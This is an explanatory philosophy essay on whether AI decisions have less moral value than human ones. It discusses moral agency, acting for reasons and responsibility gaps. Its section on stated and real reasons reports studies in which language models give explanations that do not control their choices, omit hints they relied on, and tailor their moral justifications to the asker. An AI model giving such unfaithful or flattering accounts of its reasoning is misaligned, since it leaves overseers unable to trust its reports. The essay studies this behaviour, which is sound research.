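# Whether AI decisions rank below human decisions in moral value

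## What it means to rank one decision below another

AI systems help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job and how long some offenders spend in prison. Much of the argument about these systems concerns their mistakes and biases, but philosophers and lawyers have also asked whether an AI system's decision is worth less morally than the same decision made by a human, even if the system and the human are right equally often. Cox (2026) divides the legal debate into "humanists", who defend a right to a human decision, and "machinists", who reply that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

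Jen Semler, a philosopher at Birkbeck, University of London, devised a thought experiment about this question in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). In it, an executive named Camilla must dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. They have different strengths, and Camilla does not have time to compare them. Even so, there is a correct answer, because the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger. Company policy lets her delegate the decision. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, who has a good record in such matters, or use the company's AI system, which has access to the files and is as accurate as the assistant manager. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the AI system would both pick the employee Camilla would have picked, and that both can give good reasons for the choice.

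The coin is easy to rule out because it would pick the right person only half the time and gives no reasons. It is also not a moral agent, meaning a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can be responsible for them. The assistant and the AI system are both reliable, but in Semler's view only the assistant is a moral agent. She thinks it would be morally better for Camilla to ask the assistant, and argues that using the AI system would be wrong, partly because it could harm the dismissed employee but could not wrong her.

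### Reliability, value and authority

"AI decisions rank below human ones" can mean that AI systems get more decisions wrong than people do. It can also mean that their decisions have less moral value even when they are equally reliable, or that they should have less authority, so that a person keeps the final say. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

A calendar program may be less reliable than a good secretary at arranging meetings, but few people would say that the times it chooses well have less moral worth than hers. Firms also let it book rooms without anyone's approval.

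Semler stipulates that the two deciders are equally reliable, so her claim about Camilla is about value. It does not settle who should have the final say. A company could agree that something of value is lost whenever software chooses whom to dismiss, and still let the software's choice stand because its managers have little time.

The authority to make a decision is separate from how well one decides and how valuable the decision is. The political philosopher David Estlund, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), attacked the step from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "Therefore I should rule". He was addressing the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. On his view, expertise justifies political power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and he doubts that any such claim would pass. By the same reasoning,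 an AI system could outperform every judge in the country and make rulings as valuable as theirs without having any right to rule. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview, the philosopher John Tasioulas makes the related point that people support trial by jury even if a panel of experts would decide better.

Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a ground of legitimate authority, and that mutual accountability remains important because political questions are often too complex for anyone to have robust expertise. If she is right, the case for withholding authority from an AI system is weaker where its accuracy is well established, which may be true in Camilla's company but probably is not in a legislature.

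### Outputs, decisions and actions

An AI system's output is anything it produces, such as a text, a score, a recommendation, or an operation like sending a dismissal letter. An output becomes a decision when it settles which option will happen. This can easily happen without anyone noticing. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka points out that COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, was never meant to be used alone but often is. Delegation can also be partial. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) sorts uses of language models into degrees of delegation according to judgement and control over knowledge.

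An action needs more than a decision in this thin sense. The assistant forms beliefs, desires and an intention, and then acts on them. Semler holds that existing AI systems form none of these, so their outputs are mere behaviour, like the wind knocking a person over. The phrase "AI decision" therefore leaves open whether anybody has acted. Semler concedes that "delegating" is a loose word for such cases, because Camilla cannot give a coin a task. Camilla can only commit to following the result, which looks more like deferring. Semler does not think this affects her argument, since either way Camilla has stopped deciding.

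A dismissal decision has instrumental value if it brings about something good, such as a fair result for the employee who stays, and final value if it is good for its own sake. When the assistant and the AI system pick the same person, the immediate results are the same, but the AI system's choice might still do less good indirectly, for instance by leaving managers out of practice. Anyone who thinks the AI system's choice is worth less even apart from such effects is making a claim about final value.

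One objection to that claim is that if two decisions are alike in every detail, it is hard to see how one could be better for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, philosophers traditionally treated value "in itself" and value "for its own sake" as the same thing. On that view, only a thing's own features count. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) reject this view in *A Distinction in Value*. An original painting can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relation to the artist, which a copy lacks. Princess Diana's dress is valuable because it was hers. They consider the reply that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with Diana, and answer that the wish for a connection may explain why people came to value the dress without making the dress a mere means.

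So origin can matter to final value. A further argument is needed to show that it matters in a dismissal, where the person affected may care much less about who made the decision than a collector does about who made an object. The framework is also disputed. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, maintains that intrinsic value is the basic concept and that final value either reduces to it or cannot serve its purpose. A defender of human decisions could accept this and attribute the value to the whole event of one person judging another, of which the person judging is a part.

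### Worse and wrong

One of Semler's conclusions about Camilla, "It would be better to ask the assistant," ranks two options. The other, "It would be wrong to use the AI system," forbids one of them. Moral philosophers distinguish these claims because an option can be worse and still permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of a bystander at a fire who could save a child only by suffering severe burns. Saving the child would be better, but the bystander is allowed to stand back.

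One explanation is that a reason can have two weights, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it. Suppose that avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. An act is permissible if no alternative has a requiring weight greater than the act's justifying weight. Standing back is therefore permissible, because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the rescue's requiring weight of 100. The rescue is also permissible, because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 5 for standing back. On one version of the theory, the rescue is still better because it has more requiring weight. Camilla's lack of time might work in the same way, excusing her use of the AI system without making it the better choice.

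A decision can also be impermissible even if it brings about a better result. Most people think this is true of killing one innocent person to save two strangers. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do, partly because others can know the machine's behaviour in advance and adjust their own.

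A consideration can also count against an option without deciding the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. Philosophers call each of these a pro tanto reason, and what one ought to do all things considered depends on how they weigh against each other. That an AI system is not a moral agent could be a good reason against using it and still be outweighed by other reasons in most cases.

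### How strong the preference is

Now suppose the assistant picks the right employee in 90 cases out of 100 and the AI system in 95. What Camilla should do depends on how much priority human decisions have.

Tie-breaking priority favours the human only when all else is equal. Under this rule, Camilla should ask the assistant in Semler's original case, but she should use the AI system if it is five points ahead, or even a tenth of a point ahead.

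Under weighted priority, a human decision has some value that greater accuracy can outweigh. Let *h* and *a* be the accuracy of the human and of the AI system, *L* the loss from dismissing the wrong person, and *w* the value of having a person decide. Camilla should ask the assistant if *w* is greater than (*a* − *h*) × *L*, which here is a twentieth of the harm of a wrongful dismissal. Higher stakes don't settle the question, because they raise *L* and may also raise *w*.

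Absolute priority favours the human however large the gap in accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes the philosopher James Griffin's definition of this structure, which he called "trumping": any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. Under trumping, Camilla should ask the assistant even if he did little better than the coin. That is hard to accept, because many people do not give absolute priority even to the right to life. They would not kill one person to save two, but they think it permissible to kill one to save a billion. Griffin's weaker notion, "discontinuity", is easier to defend. On one version, once there is enough of one value, any amount of the other outranks a further increase in the first. For Camilla, this would mean that a decider must first be accurate enough, and that beyond this point a human decision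 outranks any extra accuracy.

Semler treats the preference for human decisions as more than a tie-break, since she says that high-stakes and difficult moral decisions should generally stay with people. But she does not give human decisions absolute priority in every case. She allows an AI calendar to choose whose meeting comes first, and an employee to waive her claim to a human decision.

A promise or rule can create what looks like an absolute priority without anyone ranking one decision below another. Some philosophers believe in exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. If Camilla has promised her staff that speed and cost will play no part in how she handles dismissals, she should ignore the AI system's speed, however great. She can do so while believing that its decisions are just as good as the assistant's.

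### What equal accuracy leaves out

Philosophers assume equal accuracy to find out whether anything else matters. If frequent mistakes were the only complaint against AI decisions, better engineering would answer it. Machinists use what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument to claim that the principles behind a right to a human decision support only a right to a better one. When both deciders are equally good, that right gives no reason to prefer the human, so humanists have to give another reason.

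Real people and real systems differ in accuracy, sometimes by a lot, and the size of the difference matters to anyone who accepts weighted priority. Two equally accurate deciders can also make different mistakes. If Camilla's assistant and the AI system are each right nine times in ten, they may still disagree in as many as one case in five, because their errors need not fall on the same people. Susienka notes that COMPAS produced more false alarms about black defendants and more false reassurance about white ones, though its owner rejects many of the criticisms. She adds that a bank may prefer a system that rejects some sound borrowers to one that accepts a few bad ones. Somebody has to choose which errors to accept, and an accuracy figure does not show who chose or why. In moral matters, people and AI systems may even err in opposite directions. According to Kozminski University's *Does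 AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, language models usually err towards caution, finding a problem where many people see none.

Judging decisions by their accuracy also presupposes a correct answer. Semler stipulates one, but Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, doubts that there always is one. A judge deciding bail must consider the risk that the accused will abscond, the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on any dependants, and there may be no single best way to combine them. Some of the variation between judges would then be acceptable rather than mistaken. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) contends that AI agents cannot identify such cases, where the options are incommensurable. A person and an AI system that are equally accurate on clear cases could therefore differ on hard ones. The paper does not conclude that people should always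 step in, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

### Output, process and relation

Even when all of this has been evened out, the AI system's decision may still lack something in how it was reached. Tasioulas suggests that for a cancer diagnosis, the output may be nearly all that matters, and a patient can be indifferent to whether a doctor or a program produced it. Criminal sentencing seems different to him. A robot judge might be less biased than a human one, but something could still be lost in how the sentence is reached, including a reciprocity among fellow citizens that he regards as central to the rule of law.

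The idea that process matters is old. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a dialogue comparing a doctor who wins the patient's cooperation before treating the illness with one who simply treats it. Cleinias, one of the speakers, prefers the doctor who persuades. The example does not fully separate process from results, because the other doctor's method also makes the patient more hostile.

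Susienka locates the value in a relation. Judges, doctors and citizens have duties to the particular people whose lives they decide about, and she thinks something is lost when they pass those duties to an AI system, even if human experts would have agreed with every decision. Focusing on this relation can lead to different judgments than focusing on the process of deciding. If Camilla hired an outside consultant who had never met either employee, a moral agent would still be weighing the reasons, so the decision would count as action rather than behaviour in Semler's sense. But someone who cares about the relation between a manager and her staff might object to the consultant nearly as much as to the software.

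Those who rank AI decisions lower give several reasons. The AI system may not be an agent that acts for moral reasons. Perhaps nobody is responsible if it picks the wrong employee, or deserves credit if it picks the right one. It may be that no one has wronged the dismissed employee, or that she has not received the respect another person owes her. Camilla may lose a skill, or a part of her moral life, by delegating such choices. And people may be entitled to the final say over one another's affairs however good the machine becomes. A reason against ranking AI decisions lower is that an employee may keep her job only if the more accurate decider makes the choice.

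## Moral agency and acting for reasons

The claim that AI outputs are mere behaviour is part of a larger argument by Semler, that these outputs lack a kind of value that a person's decisions can have. The argument has five steps:

1. Only a moral agent can perform a moral action.
2. AI systems are not moral agents.
3. So their outputs are not moral actions. At best they are mere behaviour that matches what morality requires.
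4. Moral action has value for its own sake, and mere behaviour lacks that value.
5. So the outputs of AI systems lack it too, however accurate they are.

Few people would dispute that moral action needs a moral agent. If a pedestrian slips on an icy pavement and hurts her back, the ice caused the harm but did nothing wrong. Semler admits that strict consequentialists, who judge everything by its effects, may not care whether an event was an action, and that her argument will not persuade them.

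The claim that moral action has value for its own sake is less secure. Semler compares moral action to promising. It is valuable that people can make promises, even though they sometimes break them, but making 101 promises is not better than making 100. The comparison supports the value of having a practice, but it gives less support to the idea that each moral action adds value, and Camilla has only one decision to make. Malicious decisions are also moral actions. An assistant who dismissed the right employee out of spite would have acted in Semler's full sense, and it is hard to see why his decision would be worth more than the software's. If single decisions have this value, it probably depends on the reasons behind them.

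### Rival conditions for moral agency

Whether AI systems are moral agents depends on the criteria for moral agency. In 2004, Floridi and Sanders proposed an undemanding set, requiring only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A spam filter could have all three, since it takes in messages and sorts them, can change its state without an outside prompt, and revises its own rules as users correct it. The answer also depends on what they call the level of abstraction, which is roughly how much detail an observer takes into account. Someone who reads every line of the filter's code may see only a machine following fixed rules. Their account doesn't require a mind, and it separates agency from responsibility. They say Oedipus was the source of an evil when he killed his father and married his mother, but was not responsible for it.

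Semler replies that anyone who revises the concept this far must give a reason, and that better technology is not one. She cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remark that learning to climb taller trees does not bring anyone closer to the moon. Defenders of AI decisions can use the low standard to count many AI systems as moral agents, but if a spam filter can perform moral actions, there is little reason to think that moral action is valuable for its own sake.

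Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's thesis, argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel. In 2021 she called algorithms "moral zombies", after philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as humans do but experience nothing. She argues that a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it is to inflict pain, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

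Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks for more than Floridi and Sanders but does not ask for feeling. She requires four capacities:

- **Action.** Beliefs, desires and intentions bring about what the agent does.
- **Moral concepts.** The agent can apply ideas such as wrongness.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The agent would behave differently if the moral reasons were different, and it treats them as moral reasons.
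- **Moral understanding.** The agent grasps why an act is wrong and how moral reasons bear on one another.

In her thesis, Semler argues that a being with only two of the four capacities, action and moral concepts, can act wrongly, but that it needs all four to be responsible for what it does. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a cognitive impairment and kills a woman without meaning to. He understands to some extent that he has done something wrong, and Semler thinks he did act wrongly but is not responsible for it. Similarly, people who say that a child was wrong to punch a classmate mean it literally, even if they do not hold the child fully responsible. A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but it cannot act wrongly because it has no concept of wrongness.

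This makes the mere-behaviour argument easier to defeat than it first seems. An AI system with beliefs, goals and a working concept of wrongness would perform moral actions even if it were no more responsible for them than Lennie is.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Véliz and Semler disagree about phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that its information is available to it for memory and reasoning. A zombie would have access consciousness. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away, but it would feel no pain.

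Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions need no feeling. In her examples, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Thea's desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard needs no feeling either. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but her intention to raise it has no feel of its own. The main theories of belief define it in terms of internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, without mentioning feeling. Some theories of desire do mention pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the desire.

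These examples all involve conscious people. Kaitlyn may feel nothing about Switzerland, but she has feelings about other things, and Véliz could argue that only beings with feelings can have beliefs. The theories of belief therefore support Semler's case more strongly than the examples do.

Moral understanding is harder to separate from feeling. Semler points out that a blind person's concept of an apple probably differs from a sighted person's, but both have the concept. Similarly, people born unable to feel physical pain can know that it is wrong to hurt others. But they have felt other kinds of distress, so their case does not show what a being with no feelings could understand.

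If Véliz is right, an AI system would have to feel to be a moral agent, however well it reasoned. On Semler's view, moral agency depends on whether the system has beliefs and goals and can respond to moral reasons, and researchers can look for evidence of that.

### Beliefs and goals in current systems

Semler concluded in January 2025 that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She tested them against two theories of mind. According to the first, interpretivism, a thing has beliefs if treating it as having them helps explain and predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the design stance, which explains a thing by what its makers built it to do, as people do with an alarm clock.

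Semler argues that the design stance explains language models better. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it. When researchers asked a chatbot to generate its last answer again, it named a different object each time, always one that fitted its earlier answers. Language models also did better at decoding a cipher when the hidden message was a common phrase. A belief about how the cipher works would not explain this, but a system built to predict likely text would behave this way. She makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a chess program whose learning stopped when its training ended. If chess gained a new rule, AlphaZero would keep breaking it however many games it lost.

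The second theory, representationalism, identifies beliefs with internal representations of things in the world. Semler draws on a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a clever octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns of English so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. The octopus fails when the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials he has, because it has never connected words with things. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a being with language but no senses could still learn about the world from what others tell it. Semler answers that Chalmers has shown only that a thinker could do without senses, not that a language model thinks.

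Some of Semler's evidence is out of date. She cites failures of arithmetic, planning and multi-step inference in models such as GPT-4 and o1, but the leading models of late 2026 reason far better. The twenty-questions result and the argument from fixed training are less affected because they do not depend on poor reasoning. But describing how a system works may not be enough to show that it lacks beliefs. Semler herself quotes Millière and Buckner's warning against arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. A language model predicts the next word, but it might do so using internal states that function as beliefs.

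Functionalists think that this would be enough. They define a mental state by its causal role, and *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that an AI system whose internal states are functionally identical to human beliefs has beliefs. The remaining question is whether any system has such states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire already apply to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with memories and plans stored in ordinary language. Developers design these records to work the way people ordinarily think beliefs and desires work. A functionalist who takes the roles from common sense should therefore accept that language agents have beliefs and desires, but one who takes them from the scientific psychology of humans may not, because language agents and humans work so differently inside. Language agents also weaken Semler's point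 about AlphaZero, since a program that stores a new rule in its memory can follow that rule in the next game.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies to AI the conditions for agency that List and Pettit devised for groups such as companies. An agent must represent how things are, have motivational states that specify how things should be, and be able to intervene when the two differ. Dai thinks a capable language model could meet all three. Its weights and activations represent the world, its prompt and fine-tuning supply the motivation, and it intervenes by generating text. But to be responsible, an agent must also have enough control to act on its moral judgements, and she doubts that AI systems have it. She adds that they are not agents at all on a rival view, which requires an agent's decisions to come from its own desires.

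Other recent work is more sceptical. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the models have functional understanding, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence for the forms of agency that people attribute to them. Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may not intend them to. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a responsible agent must commit itself to what it does, and that drawing an output at random from a set of probabilities is not a choice. A functionalist can agree that the random draw is not a choice and reply that any choosing happens in the computation that sets the probabilities.

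Whether current AI systems act at all depends heavily on which theory of mind one assumes. Semler's claim that they are not fully responsible agents has broader support, because Dai and Keshet reach the same conclusion through different arguments.

### Whether training can supply moral reasons

A system could have beliefs and goals and still be indifferent to morality. Semler argues that the usual way of making chatbots well behaved leaves them indifferent in this way. Developers ask people to rank answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the model would have learned to give those. She compares the model to a man whose only reason for keeping a sexist joke to himself is that the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is not a moral reason.

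The same reasoning seems to apply to children, who learn partly from praise and scolding and might have learned cruelty from crueller parents. Semler answers that children later become able to question the principles they grew up with, and that AI systems do not seem to. Tests of AI systems' moral reasoning are relevant to this claim because it concerns what the systems can do.

On one such test, in which people weigh the considerations in a moral dilemma, researchers reported that GPT-4 reasoned at the level of graduate students. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that such results reflect style. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used other models to sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The models reached the top two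 stages in 86% of their answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. Stage four, where respect for rules dominates, accounts for about half of human answers but only 10% of the models'. Even the smallest model argued mostly from abstract principles, and changing the prompt made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models learned in training what mature moral argument sounds like.

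High scores alone do not show this, since a philosophy lecturer might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. The stronger evidence is that some models argued from universal principles and then picked an option that fitted a lower stage. For most models the justification and the choice broadly agreed, and the gap was smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests cannot establish whether a model genuinely reasons about morality.

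*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that people can judge models' moral justifications to be as good as those of professional ethicists, or better, but that models also adjust their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The second finding makes models look more like the man with the joke.

### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose two soldiers hold their fire at a checkpoint, one because the people approaching are civilians and the other only because he fears a court martial. The outcome is the same, but most people think better of the first soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply this difference to autonomous weapons. They argue that even if a weapon made exactly the choices a good soldier would make, it could not make them for the right reasons, so its choices would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

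This argument does not assume that AI outputs are mere behaviour. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser insist that autonomous weapons do make decisions, and say that a bullet that chose its own targets "would be a very different bullet indeed". Semler replies that a hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind, but that does not make it an agent. Even if she is wrong and the weapon does act, it could still act without regard for the reasons that make its choice right.

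But the argument does not rank every human decision above every AI decision. Suppose the assistant picked the right employee because he disliked her accent. The AI system might pick her without any such dislike, and many people would think its decision was at least as good as his. If a decision gets its value from the reasons behind it, a decision made for bad reasons does not have that value just because a human made it.

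In "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021), Robert Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice to forgive means more from somebody who has forgiven a serious wrong than from a machine producing the same words. This argument is persuasive about advice, but it has less bearing on Camilla's decision, because the dismissed employee may know nothing about the assistant's life and may not need to.

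### The syntax monster

In the 2024 article *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi applies a similar idea to courts. He imagines a Martian who knows every physical fact and can use the laws of physics to predict which ink marks a human judge will put on paper. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts the judge's ruling, word for word, from statistical patterns in other texts. Suppose both become judges, and each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings.

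When Tom asks why, the Martian can only explain that particles were arranged in a certain way, and the monster that certain characters appear together with a certain regularity. Neither is the kind of answer that could justify making Tom pay. Human judges can give explanations of this sort too, for example that judges seem to hand down harsher sentences when they have not had lunch, but nobody would accept that as the ground of a ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires only that a judge's rationale be the right kind of answer, even if it fails to justify the decision. He concludes that any AI judge that works from correlations will not meet this requirement, even if its rulings are indistinguishable from a human's. He has no such objection to the monster as an economist, because market forecasts rest on correlations anyway.

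If the monster predicts the ruling word for word, however, it also predicts the judge's reasons. Tom would receive a document with the explanation he asked for, for example that he had broken a contract, but the monster would not have based its decision on that explanation. The objection therefore depends on whether a reason has to produce a decision or only has to be available to justify it.

Philosophers of action usually say that someone acts for a reason only if the right mental states cause the action. For example, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck is responding to what makes the act right, even though he could not state it as his reason, and that what moves him matters more than what he would say.

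An appeal court, by contrast, reads the written judgment and asks whether its reasons are sound. If a judge reaches a conclusion on a hunch and then finds good legal grounds for it, the ruling normally stands.

Even so, a written reason has to affect decisions. If Tom must pay because he broke a contract, other people who break contracts in the same way should have to pay too. If a judge's stated reasons had no influence on the rulings, the judge might decide the next case the other way, and nobody could use those reasons as a guide. This suggests a requirement that falls between the two views. The decision must vary with the reason given for it, whatever is going on inside the decider. People and AI systems can both fail this requirement, and researchers have tested both.

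### Stated reasons and real ones

People often misreport their reasons. In an experiment published by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that experiments have long suggested that irrelevant features of a situation also sway people's moral judgements. If so, the assistant manager's account of his choice may also be partly invented.

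Semler accepts that people rationalise, but argues that they still have the capacity to respond to moral reasons, even if they sometimes fail to use it, whereas AI systems lack that capacity. There is also evidence that people know their own reasons better than the stocking experiment suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several features, as when renting a home, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with a computer model of the actual choices. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person but was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. The studies did not test moral choices, in which people may have more motive to flatter themselves.

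For language models, much of the evidence comes from their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write out before an answer. Researchers add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and look for it in the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, although they were more faithful than models not trained to reason. The result may depend on how much the model needs the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not solve the task without it. On other tasks it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

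Other tests are more favourable to the models. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied models that had learned to give particular weights to the features of the options they chose between. The models could report those weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examined dilemmas in which extra context led models to save the smaller of two groups. The models' written reasoning usually named that context when it had a clear main rationale. Without the extra context, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes argued for one option and picked the other, apparently because it had confused the two.

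Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test something close to the requirement that decisions vary with their stated reasons. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a slightly different case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

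(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to about 37%. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, and they did so more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

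But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would have seen a respectable moral reason, but that reason did not control the choice.

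The researchers found this by changing one detail and asking again. Camilla could test her company's AI system the same way, by altering a line in an employee's file and checking whether the system still chose the same person for the reason it gave. This test would be much harder to run on the assistant manager, who would remember the first file.

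## Responsibility for harm done by AI decisions

Suppose the AI system in Semler's example picks the wrong employee. If the assistant manager had made that mistake, his colleagues could blame him if he had been careless. It is less clear whom they could blame for the system's mistake. If there is nobody to blame, AI decisions might be worth less than human ones even when both go wrong equally often.

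### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, called this problem the responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control over what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
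4. So when such a machine does harm, there are cases in which nobody is responsible.

Most writers on the subject take the third premise for granted, though *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes it.

According to Matthias, having enough control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle does not know the relevant facts, and a passenger who falls on someone when the bus brakes has no choice about falling. Most people would not blame either of them.

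With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

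Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower adjust to traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators had changed their own settings since it installed them. In another example, a vehicle on Mars records what different kinds of terrain look like and how hard they are to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars.

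Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control over their systems as programming methods change. Someone who writes a program line by line can check every line. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer from tests what it will do. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its makers cannot remove them all in advance.

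Many current systems do not learn while in use. A bank may train a credit model once and leave it unchanged for a year, and a language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. But nobody can interpret these systems' weights either, so part of Matthias's second premise still applies to them.

The word "control" raises a more serious difficulty. The elevator company could not control what the elevators did that day, but it did control whether to sell elevators that learn by trial and error. Matthias accepts that the company might be responsible for failing to warn its customers, but treats this as a separate point. He also says that knowing how often elevators perform badly does not settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for harm they could predict only statistically. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge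 onto a motorway does not know whether he will hit a car, or which one. If he hits one, he is to blame, because he had no good reason to take the risk.

If control over whether to take a risk is enough for responsibility, the second premise is false, because the makers and users of AI systems often have that control. If it is not enough, the first premise is false, because the man on the bridge is clearly responsible. The argument works best where taking the risk was reasonable. Matthias also gives an example of this, a program that looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a cancer diagnosis may suffer badly, but it is hard to say what the designers should have done differently.

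### War crimes and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make such mistakes. The commanding officer did not choose the target and could not predict the choice. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons at all, whereas Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap.

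Sparrow's premise may be too strong. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place through no one's fault, and few people conclude that armies should never use artillery. He could answer that a shell does not pick its target. But then his objection would be to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and it would apply even if a general had agreed to take the blame.

John Danaher, of the University of Galway, was more concerned with how people react to harm. In 2016 he argued that people strongly want to see someone punished for it. If a robot does the harm, they may find that the robot is not a suitable target for punishment and that no human deserves it. Danaher called this a retribution gap. He worried that people would look for a scapegoat, or lose trust in the law when it failed to punish anyone.

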